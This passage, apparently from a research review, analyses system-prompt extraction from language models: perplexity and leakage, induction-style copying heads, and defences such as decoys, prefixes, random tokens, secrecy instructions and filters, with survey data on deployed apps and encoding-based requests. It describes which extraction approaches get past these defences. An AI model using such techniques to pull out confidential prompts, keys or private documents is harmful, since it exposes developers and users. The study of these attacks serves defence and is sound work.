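| Random tokens inserted | 78.10 | 85% | 66% | 14% | 72% | 67% | 22% |

On Llama-2, the rephrasing that lowered perplexity raised the leak rate at 100 percent similarity from 37 to 67 percent, as the hypothesis predicts. But the rephrasing that raised perplexity also raised the leak rate, to 59 percent, while the hypothesis predicts a drop below 37 percent.

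Liang and colleagues suggest that the rephrased prompts were still familiar to language models because language models had written them. This may be right, but then perplexity cannot be the measure of familiarity, because the second set of rephrased prompts had higher perplexity than the originals. Testing the hypothesis would require another way to identify familiar text before measuring how often it leaks.

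If having a model rephrase prompts raises leakage by itself, the fairest comparison is between the two rephrased sets. On Llama-2, the more predictable set leaked more (67 versus 59 percent), but the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either result (20 and 15 points). On GPT-3.5, the less predictable set leaked slightly more (34 versus 30 percent). Neither result is good evidence that perplexity affects leakage.

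Rewriting a prompt changes more than its familiarity. A model rewriting terse instructions may turn them into complete sentences, change their length, or remove an ending that would lead the model receiving the prompt to begin the task. Any of these changes could make the text easier to recite. To test whether authorship matters, researchers could have two models each rewrite the same prompts at matched length and perplexity, then test both sets on both models. If authorship matters, each model should leak its own versions more often than the other's.

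Leakage did not follow perplexity under other changes to the prompts either. Adding a secrecy instruction gave the Llama-2 prompts an average perplexity of 78.27, almost the same as inserting random tokens. But the leak rate at 100 percent similarity was 29 percent with the secrecy instruction and 14 percent with random tokens. Adding a repeated meaningless prefix lowered perplexity to 6.18, but the leak rate also fell, to 6 percent.

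### Random tokens

Random insertion looks like the best evidence for the hypothesis only when leaks are counted at 100 percent similarity. It doubled the prompts' perplexity, and Llama-2's leak rate at that threshold fell from 37 to 14 percent. The relative drop was smaller at lower thresholds: from 60 to 36 percent at a similarity of 90 percent, from 62 to 50 at 80, and from 68 to 66 at 70.

This is the pattern we would expect if the model still recited the prompt but made mistakes with the inserted symbols. Suppose a prompt has 20 words with 8 symbols scattered between them, and each word or symbol counts as one token. A reply that reproduces every word but only 4 of the symbols has 24 tokens and needs 4 insertions to match the altered prompt, so its similarity is 1 − 4/24, or 0.83. It counts as a leak at thresholds of 70 and 80 percent but not at 90 or 100. Comparing the reply with the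 original wording would not help, because the 4 symbols it reproduced would then count as errors.

One of Liang and colleagues' examples shows this. They scattered symbols through an instruction to classify the sentiment of a text. The recovered version had the whole instruction in readable order, with some of the symbols missing and a few others moved. Anyone could delete the remaining symbols and use the prompt.

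The GPT-3.5 results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Random insertion increased leakage of 3-token fragments from 41 to 72 percent and of 12-token fragments from 18 to 40 percent. The inserted tokens made the prompts longer, so there were more fragments to match, but leakage at 70 percent similarity also rose, from 48 to 67 percent. One possible reason is that a garbled instruction is hard to paraphrase or carry out, so a model that answers at all is more likely to copy it. These unfamiliar prompts leaked more often than ordinary ones, which counts against even the weaker claim that familiarity is necessary for leakage.

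The insertions also lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on five of six standard language tasks, including a drop from 73 to 62 percent on recognising duplicate questions. This fits Gonen and colleagues' finding that less familiar prompts perform worse. The lost accuracy is a serious drawback of using random insertions to prevent perfect copies.

### Function descriptions

Liang and colleagues did not compare the perplexity of the function descriptions with that of the prose prompts, so their experiment does not show that the descriptions were more familiar. The descriptions plausibly had lower perplexity, because JSON repeats the same brackets and field names and models see a great deal of it in training.

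But low average perplexity would not explain why whole descriptions leak. A perfect copy must include the web addresses and keys, which are the least predictable parts. Suppose that 90 tokens of a 100-token description have b = 0.9 and the other 10 have b = 1/1,000. The perplexity is only 2.2, despite the 10 difficult tokens. In the copying model above with K = 1,000, each difficult token is copied correctly about half the time, so the whole description is copied correctly in about 0.1 percent of attempts. A description with the same length and perplexity but equally predictable tokens would be copied correctly in 89 percent of attempts.

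Unusual strings may be easier to copy because they are easy to find, whereas in the copying model, looking back helps equally with every token. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, argue that models copy partly by finding where the last few tokens they wrote appear earlier in the context, then producing whatever came next. If that sequence occurs several times, the model may continue from the wrong place.

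Wen and colleagues repeated a short block of symbols up to a length of 1,000, then randomly changed some of the symbols. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all made perfect copies less often when more of the repeated blocks remained intact. A repeating pattern is highly predictable once under way, so these models probably copied the most predictable strings worst. The researchers did not measure perplexity, and the models were openly copying artificial strings, not disclosing hidden prompts. Still, the result shows that more predictable text can be harder to copy.

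Some features of a function description would help this kind of matching, and others would hinder it. A web address occurs once, so the model is unlikely to lose its place in the middle of it, but the field names around it may occur dozens of times. This repetition could contribute to the lower recovery that Li and colleagues found for long, structured prompts with tool descriptions.

### Related tests on newer models

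Yang and colleagues tried random insertion again on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 50 system prompts and 200 requests per model. Another language model scored how much each reply revealed, from 1 to 10. The averages were 5.4, 6.0 and 5.4, so a good deal still leaked. They didn't include undefended prompts in the comparison, so it's unclear whether, or how much, the random tokens helped.

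*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces the whole system prompt with a representation that people can't read but that is meant to make the model behave the same way. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a version of this method that uses numerical vectors in place of words reduced the leak score to about 1.1 on both Llama models. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers on Llama-2, which scored 4.3, compared with 7.2 with random insertion. These results provide little evidence about familiarity, because the model no longer has the original wording in its context and can't copy it.

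Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I've Decided to Leak*, predicted leaks from a model's internal activity just before it wrote its first token. They trained a simple classifier on this activity in Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, using up to 212 system prompts and 44 kinds of request. On new prompts, the classifier scored a leaking case above a non-leaking one about 90 percent of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B and 95 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Something in that activity is therefore closely related to leakage, but the result does not show whether familiarity with the prompt contributes to leaks.

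Researchers could test that directly by adding each prompt's perplexity to the classifier and checking whether the predictions improve. They would also need prompts that vary in perplexity but not in task or length, much as Gonen and colleagues compared different wordings of the same instruction.

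## How attention heads copy the prompt

When a model recites its system prompt, some of its attention heads link each token of the reply to the same token in the prompt. Liang and colleagues found about 8 to 10 of these copying heads in successful extractions, and the same heads were active with different prompts. The finding explains how a model recites a prompt better than it explains why the model starts. They also added text to prompts to break the link, which sharply reduced exact copying on Llama-2. The largest drops occurred where the model copied the added text instead. In a 2026 retest with more varied requests, prompts with the same additions still leaked a good deal.

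### Induction heads

The idea of a copying head comes from earlier research on how transformers repeat patterns. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. If token B followed token A the first time, then when A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to produce B next.

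A recited system prompt is a sequence that occurs twice, once in the prompt and once in the reply. Suppose the prompt contains "Always answer in French" and the model has just written "Always answer". Two heads in different layers then work together:

1. While the model processes the prompt, a head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and stores that token's identity at the current position. The position of "in" now carries the information that "answer" came before it.
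2. At the newly written "answer", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions preceded by "answer". The position of "in" matches, so it receives most of the attention.
3. The induction head passes on the identity of "in", which raises that token's probability. The model writes "in", and the same steps then lead to "French".

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the same circuit on the sequence "a b c a b" and points out that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean. An induction head can therefore copy a random key as readily as a sentence, as long as the preceding tokens identify the right place. This may be why models recited function descriptions despite the unpredictable web addresses in them.

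The circuit can't start a recitation by itself, because the induction head has nothing to match until the reply contains a token from the prompt or from the text just before it. The opening words have to come from the model's response to the user's request. Yang and colleagues associate successful requests with attention drift, a shift of attention from the secrecy instruction to the request.

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, not just for literal copying. They had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence in large ones. Large models do contain heads that fit the definition, though. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B,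 or roughly 30 of 1,024, gave an average of at least 0.3 of their attention to the token that induction would predict, and some gave it as much as 0.98.

### Measuring the link between prompt and reply

A model with a thousand heads produces a thousand attention matrices for every reply, too many to inspect by eye. Liang and colleagues therefore designed a score called SPLIt, for Single Prompt Linking Indicator. Write p₁ … p_N for the tokens of the prompt, g₁ … g_N for the tokens of the recited copy, and A(p, g) for a head's attention between a prompt token and a copied token. The score has two versions:

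α_cur = [A(p₁, g₁) × A(p₂, g₂) × … × A(p_N, g_N)]^(1/N)

α_pre = [A(p₀, g₁) × A(p₁, g₂) × … × A(p_{N−1}, g_N)]^(1/N)

α_cur and α_pre are both geometric means. α_cur measures the link between each copied token and the same token in the prompt, while α_pre measures the link between each copied token and the prompt token just before that match. The token p₀ is whatever precedes the prompt, such as a label.

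The normalised version, N-SPLIt, divides each weight by S, the head's total attention over all pairs of prompt tokens and copied tokens. This gives γ_cur = α_cur / S and γ_pre = α_pre / S.

Suppose the whole prompt is "Always answer in French", each word is one token, and the model recites it perfectly. One head has these invented attention weights:

| Copied token | "Always" in prompt | "answer" in prompt | "in" in prompt | "French" in prompt |
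|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | **0.90** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| answer | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| in | 0.05 | 0.25 | **0.40** | 0.02 |
| French | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.90** |

The weights in bold link matching tokens, so α_cur = (0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.90)^(1/4) = 0.60. For α_pre, suppose the first copied token has a weight of 0.04 on the label before the prompt. Then α_pre = (0.04 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.02)^(1/4) ≈ 0.08. The 16 weights in the table add up to 3.30, so γ_cur = 0.60/3.30 ≈ 0.18.

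A geometric mean is high only if the link is strong at every token. If the last bold weight fell from 0.90 to 0.001, α_cur would drop from 0.60 to 0.11, while the ordinary average of the four weights would drop only from 0.65 to 0.43. Liang and colleagues chose the geometric mean because attention weights are exponentials, for which an ordinary average is less stable.

Normalising helps to find heads that give little attention to the prompt but direct it precisely. If every weight in the table were a hundredth as large, α_cur would be 0.006, but γ_cur would still be 0.18. However, γ_cur cannot exceed 1/N, which it reaches when all the attention falls evenly on matching tokens. The maximum is 0.25 for a four-token prompt and 0.01 for a 100-token prompt. Normalised scores can therefore rank heads within one extraction, but comparing prompts of different lengths would require multiplying each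 score by N.

It is also unclear which step's attention α_cur measures. Liang and colleagues calculate each weight from the internal states of the two tokens. Taken literally, this means the copied token already exists when the head links it to the prompt. A high α_cur would then show attention to the prompt's copy of the word just written, whereas an induction head attends to the word that follows it in the prompt. If the weight instead belongs to the step that produces the token, a high α_cur is the induction pattern.

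Both kinds of attention occur in current models. *HeadMem* (2026) examined heads that look up words from a question in a long text. In Llama and Mistral models, these heads attended much more than other heads to the position right after a matching word (9.0 against 0.4 percent in Llama). In Qwen2.5, they instead attended more to the matching word itself (7.0 against 0.3 percent). *DySCO* (2026) reports that retrieval heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is generating, typically make up less than 5 percent of all heads.

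Neither version of SPLIt measures what a head does with the token it attends to. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that copying requires both selecting a source and transferring its content. Attention weights show only the selection. To find out whether a head contributes to a leak, researchers have to change its output and see whether the reply changes.

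### Heads that were active during leaks

Liang and colleagues compared three exact extractions with three failures in which nothing in the output matched the prompt. The raw α_pre scores did not separate the two groups. After normalisation, scores in the failures were close to zero outside the first two layers, while a few heads in the successes scored higher. Head 15 in layer 5 stood out in two of the extractions, and head 12 in layer 6 stood out in the third.

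The α_cur and γ_cur scores gave a clearer result. In the successful cases, about 8 to 10 heads scored much higher than the rest, and they were the same heads for all three prompts. None of them was in the first three layers.

The attention matrices of some of these heads contained a line parallel to the main diagonal, where each token attends to itself. The parallel line links the copied text to the original. It is parallel because the head's attention moves forward one token in the prompt each time the reply does. Liang and colleagues call this pattern "parallel translation".

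The overlap between heads in the six cases was probably not due to chance, because two random sets of ten heads in a model with 1,024 would share only about 0.1 heads on average. But six cases cannot show how often the pattern occurs or whether it holds for other models. Liang and colleagues published heatmaps for 14 more successes and 14 more failures but did not report how many of those cases had the same active heads.

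SPLIt pairs each prompt token with its copy, but a failed extraction contains no copy. SPLIt then pairs unrelated words, so the score should be low whatever caused the failure. High scores in successful extractions identify heads that are active during recitation, but lower scores in failed ones do not show that these heads determine whether the model recites or refuses.

A better comparison would be a reply in which the model repeats a paragraph supplied by the user. If the same heads were active, they would be general copying heads with no special connection to system prompts. This seems likely, because Liang and colleagues suggest that models acquire the ability in pre-training, before they learn to handle system prompts. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, which supports that suggestion, but Liang and colleagues did not test models from different stages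 of training.

SPLIt may also miss heads that copy only part of a prompt, since a few weak links pull the geometric mean down. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) criticises earlier research for focusing on fixed circuits, which do not fully explain how a model redirects its attention from one step to the next. If different heads copied different parts of a long prompt, an average over the whole prompt would understate each head's importance.

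### What removing the heads might do

Liang and colleagues suggest that pruning the 8 to 10 heads could stop a model from reciting its prompt, but they did not test this. Related experiments suggest that pruning could reduce exact copying but still let the model paraphrase the prompt.

The most relevant experiment is in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025). They measured how much each head's output increased the probability of the correct next token in a repeated random sequence, then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages on ordinary text. With 32 heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that the intact model repeated word for word. In a similar test, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as more compact code that did the same thing.

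Feucht and colleagues attribute this to a separate group of heads, which they call concept induction heads. These attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy each word's meaning as a unit. Disabling them impaired translation and synonym matching but left exact copying intact. Disabling the token-copying heads stopped the models from copying lists of nonsense tokens, but they could still copy lists of English words.

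If system prompts behave the same way, pruning would protect a random password better than instructions. An exact leak of the instructions could become a functional leak. Feucht and colleagues used models without chat training and openly gave them the text to copy, so this is still untested with hidden prompts.

Removing 8 to 10 heads may also not be enough. Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. This suggests that nearly all heads contribute something. Even if a few heads have much higher attention scores than the rest, they may not be the only ones that can copy.

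Pruning could also harm the application, because models use similar heads to find information in documents. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), disabling the main retrieval heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B made it much worse at finding a fact hidden in a long text, while disabling random heads did not. In *HeadMem*'s retrieval tests on texts of about 32,000 tokens, disabling 16 lookup heads reduced Llama's score from 82.5 to 54.4 and Qwen2.5's from 71.5 to 44.1. Disabling random heads in Qwen2.5 gave a median score of 64.2.

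Some heads may be safer to remove. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned heads that were redundant for a language-modelling benchmark and found that the models reproduced much less memorised training text, with no loss on that benchmark. This result may not apply to system prompts, which a model copies from its context rather than recalling from its weights. The heads that copy a prompt may not be the ones that are redundant for predicting ordinary text.

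A different architecture might make copying easier to control. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. The rest of the network then has only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of that size. A developer could perhaps prevent the component from copying the system prompt, but the 4 remaining heads might still copy it.

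### Adding text to break the link

Liang and colleagues tried to disrupt copying without changing the model, by adding one of three kinds of text to the system prompt:

- a sentence limiting how much text the model may refer to (20 words in their example), which they call "local lookup"
- a meaningless string of symbols, repeated several times before the real prompt
- a decoy, which is a short fake instruction presented as the system prompt and placed before the real one

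The table gives average leak rates for disguised requests:

| Added text | Llama-2, 3-token fragment | Llama-2, 70% similarity | Llama-2, 100% similarity | GPT-3.5, 3-token fragment | GPT-3.5, 70% similarity | GPT-3.5, 100% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 68% | 37% | 41% | 48% | 31% |
| Lookup limit | 53% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 26% | 15% |
| Repeated prefix | 33% | 38% | 6% | 45% | 45% | 26% |
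| Decoy | 33% | 20% | 9% | 15% | 16% | 9% |

On Llama-2, the leak rate at 100 percent similarity fell from 37 percent to 24 percent with the lookup limit, to 6 percent with the repeated prefix and to 9 percent with the decoy. On GPT-3.5, the decoy worked about equally well, but the prefix hardly helped. The prefix raised the leak rate for 12-token fragments on that model from 18 to 31 percent.

The copying heads still worked with the prefix or the decoy in place. In attention matrices from these tests, Liang and colleagues still found the parallel line, but it now linked the reply to the added text. This matches the printed replies, in which the model recited the meaningless symbols when given the prefix and the fake instruction when given the decoy.

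The induction circuit may explain why a model can get stuck repeating a prefix. Suppose the prefix occurs five times before the real prompt. Its last token is then followed four times by the start of another repetition and once by the real prompt. If an induction head divides its attention equally among these places, the real prompt gets one fifth. Each repetition in the reply adds another place where the prefix follows itself, making the model even less likely to continue to the real prompt. Wen and colleagues' finding that frontier models make more copying errors in repetitive text fits this account.

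A decoy occurs only once, so it doesn't create the same loop. It probably works because a short text labelled as the instructions is a plausible answer to a request for the instructions. In the three replies that Liang and colleagues print for the decoy, the model recited the decoy and then added labels such as "Positive" or "Not Entailment" from the hidden classification task. These replies would not count as exact leaks of the real prompt, but they show roughly what the application does.

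The lookup limit is more like an ordinary instruction than a change to the model's attention. Heads can still attend to text more than 20 words away, so any effect depends on the model following the instruction. In one printed example, the model repeated the limit itself and then continued with the real instruction. In another, its output requested a sentence of no more than 20 words to classify as positive or negative, which reveals the task. The leak rate on Llama-2 was 24 percent with the limit (standard deviation 10 points), which is not clearly better than the 29 percent (standard deviation 16 points) that Liang and colleagues measured with a plain secrecy instruction.

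Liang and colleagues conclude that these additions do not significantly harm GPT-3.5's performance, but the results vary by task. On one dataset that tests whether the model can judge if one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 74.5 to 65.5 percent with the decoy. On another dataset of this kind, the repeated prefix raised accuracy from 63.6 to 70.2 percent.

### The retest on LeakBench

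In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested the same additions on LeakBench, a benchmark which they also used to test random insertion. Its system prompts come from public collections of real-world prompts. Its requests include examples from security communities, handwritten ones from earlier research, and texts that other researchers optimised by computer to cause leaks. It also has about 5,000 ordinary questions for checking whether a protected application still works.

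GPT-4.1 scored the replies for leakage from 1 to 10. These were the averages, with a plain secrecy instruction for comparison:

| Added text | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup limit | 6.08 | 7.09 | 6.39 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.66 | 5.63 | 5.67 |
| Decoy | 5.51 | 6.20 | 5.25 |
| Random tokens | 5.37 | 6.02 | 5.40 |
| Secrecy instruction only | 4.73 | 6.14 | 5.76 |

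An average near 5.5 could mean that most replies revealed about half the prompt, or that half the replies revealed everything and scored 10 while the other half revealed nothing and scored 1. In either case, a user who could try several requests would have a good chance of learning much of the prompt.

The lookup limit had the highest leakage score on all three models. It also scored highest of the four additions for useful answers to ordinary questions, which would make sense if the models mostly ignored it. On Llama-2, all four additions did worse than a plain secrecy instruction.

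Yang and colleagues attribute these results to progress in attacks. They believe the additions were designed to resist earlier, explicit requests and fail against optimised requests and the varied strategies that users now share. A newer model alone can't explain the difference, because both studies tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

But this explanation only partly fits the earlier tests. Liang and colleagues obtained their low leak rates with disguised requests, not explicit ones. But those requests all asked the model, in some form, to repeat its instructions, and a model could plausibly respond by reciting a decoy or a meaningless prefix. A request that seeks the prompt in another way may not lead the model to recite this added text. Yang and colleagues report only averages over all their requests, so their results don't show which kinds revealed the prompt despite the additions.

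The studies also measured different things. Liang and colleagues' strictest threshold counts near-verbatim text, while the LeakBench judge also counts paraphrases. A decoy that stops exact recitation could therefore score well on the earlier test and poorly on LeakBench, even if the model's replies were identical. Feucht and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can lose much of its ability to copy word for word and still convey a text's meaning.

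## Instructions to keep the prompt secret

Developers often add a sentence telling the model not to reveal its system prompt. In controlled tests this usually lowers the leak rate, but the effect ranges from a few percentage points on some models to almost complete protection on others. A survey of 1,200 deployed applications found such an instruction in about half of the prompts that leaked. The instruction therefore often fails, but the survey can't show how much it helps. A comparison of 10,000 GPTs suggests that it stops some open requests and far fewer disguised ones. More detailed instructions tend to work better, although no study separates the effect of detail from that of length.

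### Controlled tests

Liang and colleagues appended a single sentence asking the model not to disclose the instruction, then repeated their disguised requests. These were the average leak rates:

| Model and prompt | 3-token fragment | 12-token fragment | 70% similarity | 100% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unchanged | 75% | 48% | 68% | 37% |
| Llama-2, secrecy instruction | 57% | 35% | 50% | 29% |
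| GPT-3.5, unchanged | 41% | 18% | 48% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, secrecy instruction | 18% | 12% | 28% | 20% |

The leak rate fell on every measure. But on Llama-2 the drop at 100 percent similarity was 8 points, half the standard deviation of either result. The measures also come from the same replies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Adding the sentence also slightly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on all six standard language tasks, by up to 3 points.

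The leak rates miss some disclosures, as three printed replies show. In one, the model recited its instruction repeatedly and left out only the sentence about secrecy. In another, it refused but revealed the hidden task by saying that it could not explain how to perform entailment analysis. In the third, it said it would classify sentences as positive or negative and began doing so. The last two replies revealed what the application did without containing a full copy of the prompt.

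Das and colleagues obtained much larger effects on some newer models. They tested a secrecy instruction appended to the prompt, and a "sandwich" with instructions both before and after it. Without any defence, their step-by-step request had leaked between 30 and 99 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the collection. With the defences, the leak rates were:

| Model | Multilingual collection: instruction / sandwich | ChatGPT roles: instruction / sandwich | Longer prompts: instruction / sandwich |
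|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 7.0% / 1.5% | 0% / 0% | 16.5% / 5.0% |
| Falcon-3 (7B) | 1.4% / 0.2% | 78.7% / 0% | 10.0% / 6.0% |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 68.0% / 24.0% | 64.6% / 61.4% | 74.5% / 66.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The instruction's effect can depend heavily on the prompt. With Falcon-3, the instruction nearly eliminated leakage from one collection of short prompts but barely changed it for the other, where the leakage rate without the instruction was 85.1 percent. Gemma-2 leaked most of its prompts despite the instruction, but the paper cites the model file for TxGemma, a version adapted for drug development, and the general chat version might behave differently.

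For prompts with an instruction to keep them secret, Das and colleagues report exactly the same leak rate for all three kinds of request, for every model and collection. Without a defence, the rates for the same requests differed by up to 42 points. Three separate tests are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places every time, so the figures may come from only one kind of request.

Das and colleagues also tried an ordinary software filter that blocks any reply sharing a long enough run of words with the system prompt. With the filter, no model leaked more than 5 percent of the multilingual or longer prompts. But on the very short ChatGPT roles, one kind of request still succeeded against Llama-3 in 32 percent of attempts. If a model changes a word or two of a short prompt, there may be few runs left that are long enough to trigger the filter. A filter that matches words would also miss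 a translation.

The near-perfect results for the GPT models contrast with those in *Just Ask*, which tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast in early 2026. A generic secrecy instruction lowered the average semantic similarity between the extracted and original prompts by only 6 percent, from 0.719 to 0.676. For Claude, similarity rose from 0.600 to 0.616.

Part of the contrast comes from how the studies measure leaks. Das and colleagues counted a leak only at a similarity of 0.9 or more, so a reply that described half the prompt would usually count as a success for the defence. None of the four models in *Just Ask* averaged 0.9 even without a secrecy instruction. The extraction agent in *Just Ask* can also change its approach after a refusal, whereas Li and colleagues end an attempt and count it as a failure as soon as the service refuses. A secrecy instruction that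 makes a model refuse once before revealing its prompt would therefore look effective in Li and colleagues' test but useless in *Just Ask*.

### The survey of 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues measured leakage in deployed products. They chose 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sampled by popularity, function and category to include more than the best-known applications. They took their requests from public security communities.

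Across the six platforms, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked (88.7 percent). The rates for individual platforms were 81.0, 85.0, 89.0, 90.5, 93.0 and 93.5 percent, but Yang and colleagues do not say which rate belongs to which platform.

Every leaked prompt contained the application's main task and rules. Some also contained more sensitive material:

| Content | Share of leaked prompts | Approximate number |
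|---|---|---|
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Private documents from the application's knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys and private service addresses | 1.6% | 17 |
| The platform's own rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's public policy, which Yang and colleagues quote, is that model safety problems don't fit well in a programme that pays for reports of individual bugs.

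These leak rates are probably too low because, unless a developer confirmed a leak, it counted only if at least seven of ten replies agreed. An application that reveals its prompt in half of its replies to a request would meet this rule only 17 percent of the time, although at least one of the ten replies would contain the prompt 99.9 percent of the time. A secrecy instruction that made leaks less consistent could therefore remove an application from the count without protecting its prompt from a user who repeats the request.

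### What the 52 percent leaves open

About 52 percent of the leaking applications had a secrecy instruction, and some described the prompt as confidential. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. But they could read only the prompts that leaked, so nobody knows how many of the other 136 applications had an instruction. Without that number, we can't calculate the leak rate for applications with a secrecy instruction.

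Of the 1,064 leaking applications, about 553 had an instruction and 511 did not. If x of the 136 others had one, the leak rates are

with an instruction: 553 / (553 + x)

without an instruction: 511 / (511 + 136 − x)

| Non-leaking applications with an instruction (x) | Leak rate with an instruction | Leak rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 79.0% |
| 71 | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| 120 | 82.2% | 97.0% |
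| 136 | 80.3% | 100% |

The two rates are equal when x is about 71, because instructions are then equally common among leaking and non-leaking applications. Applications with an instruction leaked more often than the rest if x is lower than that, and less often if it is higher. Whatever x is, at least 80 percent of the applications with an instruction leaked, so a developer can't rely on one. But the figures are compatible with instructions having prevented a fifth of leaks or none.

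Even if we knew the true value of x, we could not tell how much the instruction helps. The six platforms use different models, so the instruction could appear effective because it was more common on platforms whose models leak less. Developers who add the instruction may also write longer prompts or have more to protect. A better test would run the same applications with and without the instruction.

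### A comparison of 10,000 GPTs

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, come closer to the missing comparison. Between July and October 2024 they tested 10,000 GPTs on OpenAI's platform. They tried open requests first, then disguised ones if those failed. They then asked the remaining GPTs about their functions over several turns to reconstruct their instructions.

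Open requests succeeded against 9,515 of the 10,000 GPTs. Wei and colleagues report that 2,157 of the 10,000 had a secrecy statement and that 77.5 percent of those, or about 1,672, leaked to open requests. The other 7,843 leaks must have come from GPTs without a statement. That is also the total number of GPTs without one, so all of them leaked, and all 485 GPTs that resisted had a statement.

That result is suspiciously neat. Wei and colleagues never obtained the original instructions of 107 of the 485, so they could not have read a secrecy statement in them. They may have inferred it from the fact that these GPTs resisted. The calculation for the survey can show how much this matters:

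| Type of request | If all 107 had a statement: leak rate with / without | If none of the 107 did: leak rate with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Open only | 77.5% / 100% | 81.6% / 98.7% |
| Open, then disguised | 95.0% / 100% | 100% / 98.7% |

Under either assumption, GPTs with a statement leaked their prompts less often in response to open requests, by 17 to 23 percentage points. When disguised requests were included, the difference was at most 5 points, and its direction was uncertain. Wei and colleagues revised many of the disguised requests by hand after seeing a GPT's replies, so the rates that include them reflect a determined attacker. This still compares different GPTs, but all of them ran on the same company's models, which removes one of the main problems with the survey of six platforms.

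The survey's results would fit the same pattern if nearly all of the 136 resistant applications had an instruction to keep the prompt secret. That is plausible, though the two studies used different requests and standards of proof.

### Requests for the prompt in another format

A secrecy instruction may stop a model from showing its prompt as ordinary text without stopping it from converting the prompt into another form. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested this in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, using prompts that contained sensitive details such as service identifiers and confidential policies. They wrote 80 prompts and kept the 46 that all their models consistently refused to reveal when asked directly. After checking that each model could produce various formats and encodings, they asked for the same prompts in those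 forms.

Another language model judged whether each reply disclosed anything protected, including fragments and paraphrases. Formats that rearranged the text but left the words readable generally caused more leakage than codes that disguised the letters. Sahu and colleagues infer that the models treated the request as a harmless formatting task. If the models had leaked mainly because they failed to recognise disguised words, the codes should have caused more leakage.

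They then had a reasoning model rewrite the system instructions. The table gives average leak rates for three structured data formats, before and after the rewriting:

| Model | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81% | 57% |
| Mistral Small | 70% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 70% | 38% |
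| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 20% |

These averages come from the separate results for each format. The paper's summary gives higher figures for the first four models, such as 98 percent for GPT-4.1 mini before the rewriting, which cannot be an average of the three formats' results. The percentages for the last three models fit samples of about 30 prompts rather than 46.

The rewrite added explicit rules against partial disclosure, conditions for refusal, and a statement that confidentiality takes priority over other requests. In the printed example, the original instruction already prohibited revealing a key "in any form", which literally covers every format. The failure therefore came from how the models applied the rule, and stating it at greater length helped. Yang and colleagues link such failures to attention drift.

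Llama-3-8B benefited least from the new instructions, and for three of the character encodings it leaked slightly more often than before. Sahu and colleagues report no test of whether the applications still worked well, so the new instructions may also have made them refuse some ordinary requests. The model that rewrote the instructions also judged whether they had worked. People checked a random sample of its verdicts, but the paper does not report how often they agreed.

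### Wording, specificity and position

The instructions that held up best in tests by Wei and colleagues were longer and more specific. Instructions that failed against open requests mostly just prohibited disclosure. Those that failed only against disguised requests also listed examples of requests to refuse and gave the model a fixed reply. The most resistant instructions that Wei and colleagues could read also described suspicious behaviour and required the fixed reply to anything outside the application's subject. Some GPTs still leaked in response to a request that their instructions explicitly listed as forbidden.

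Wei and colleagues sorted the instructions by which requests had gotten the model to reveal the prompt anyway, then looked for differences in the wording. This comparison can't show which difference mattered. A long instruction with examples may work because of the examples, because it takes up more of the prompt, or because the developer who wrote it also tested it.

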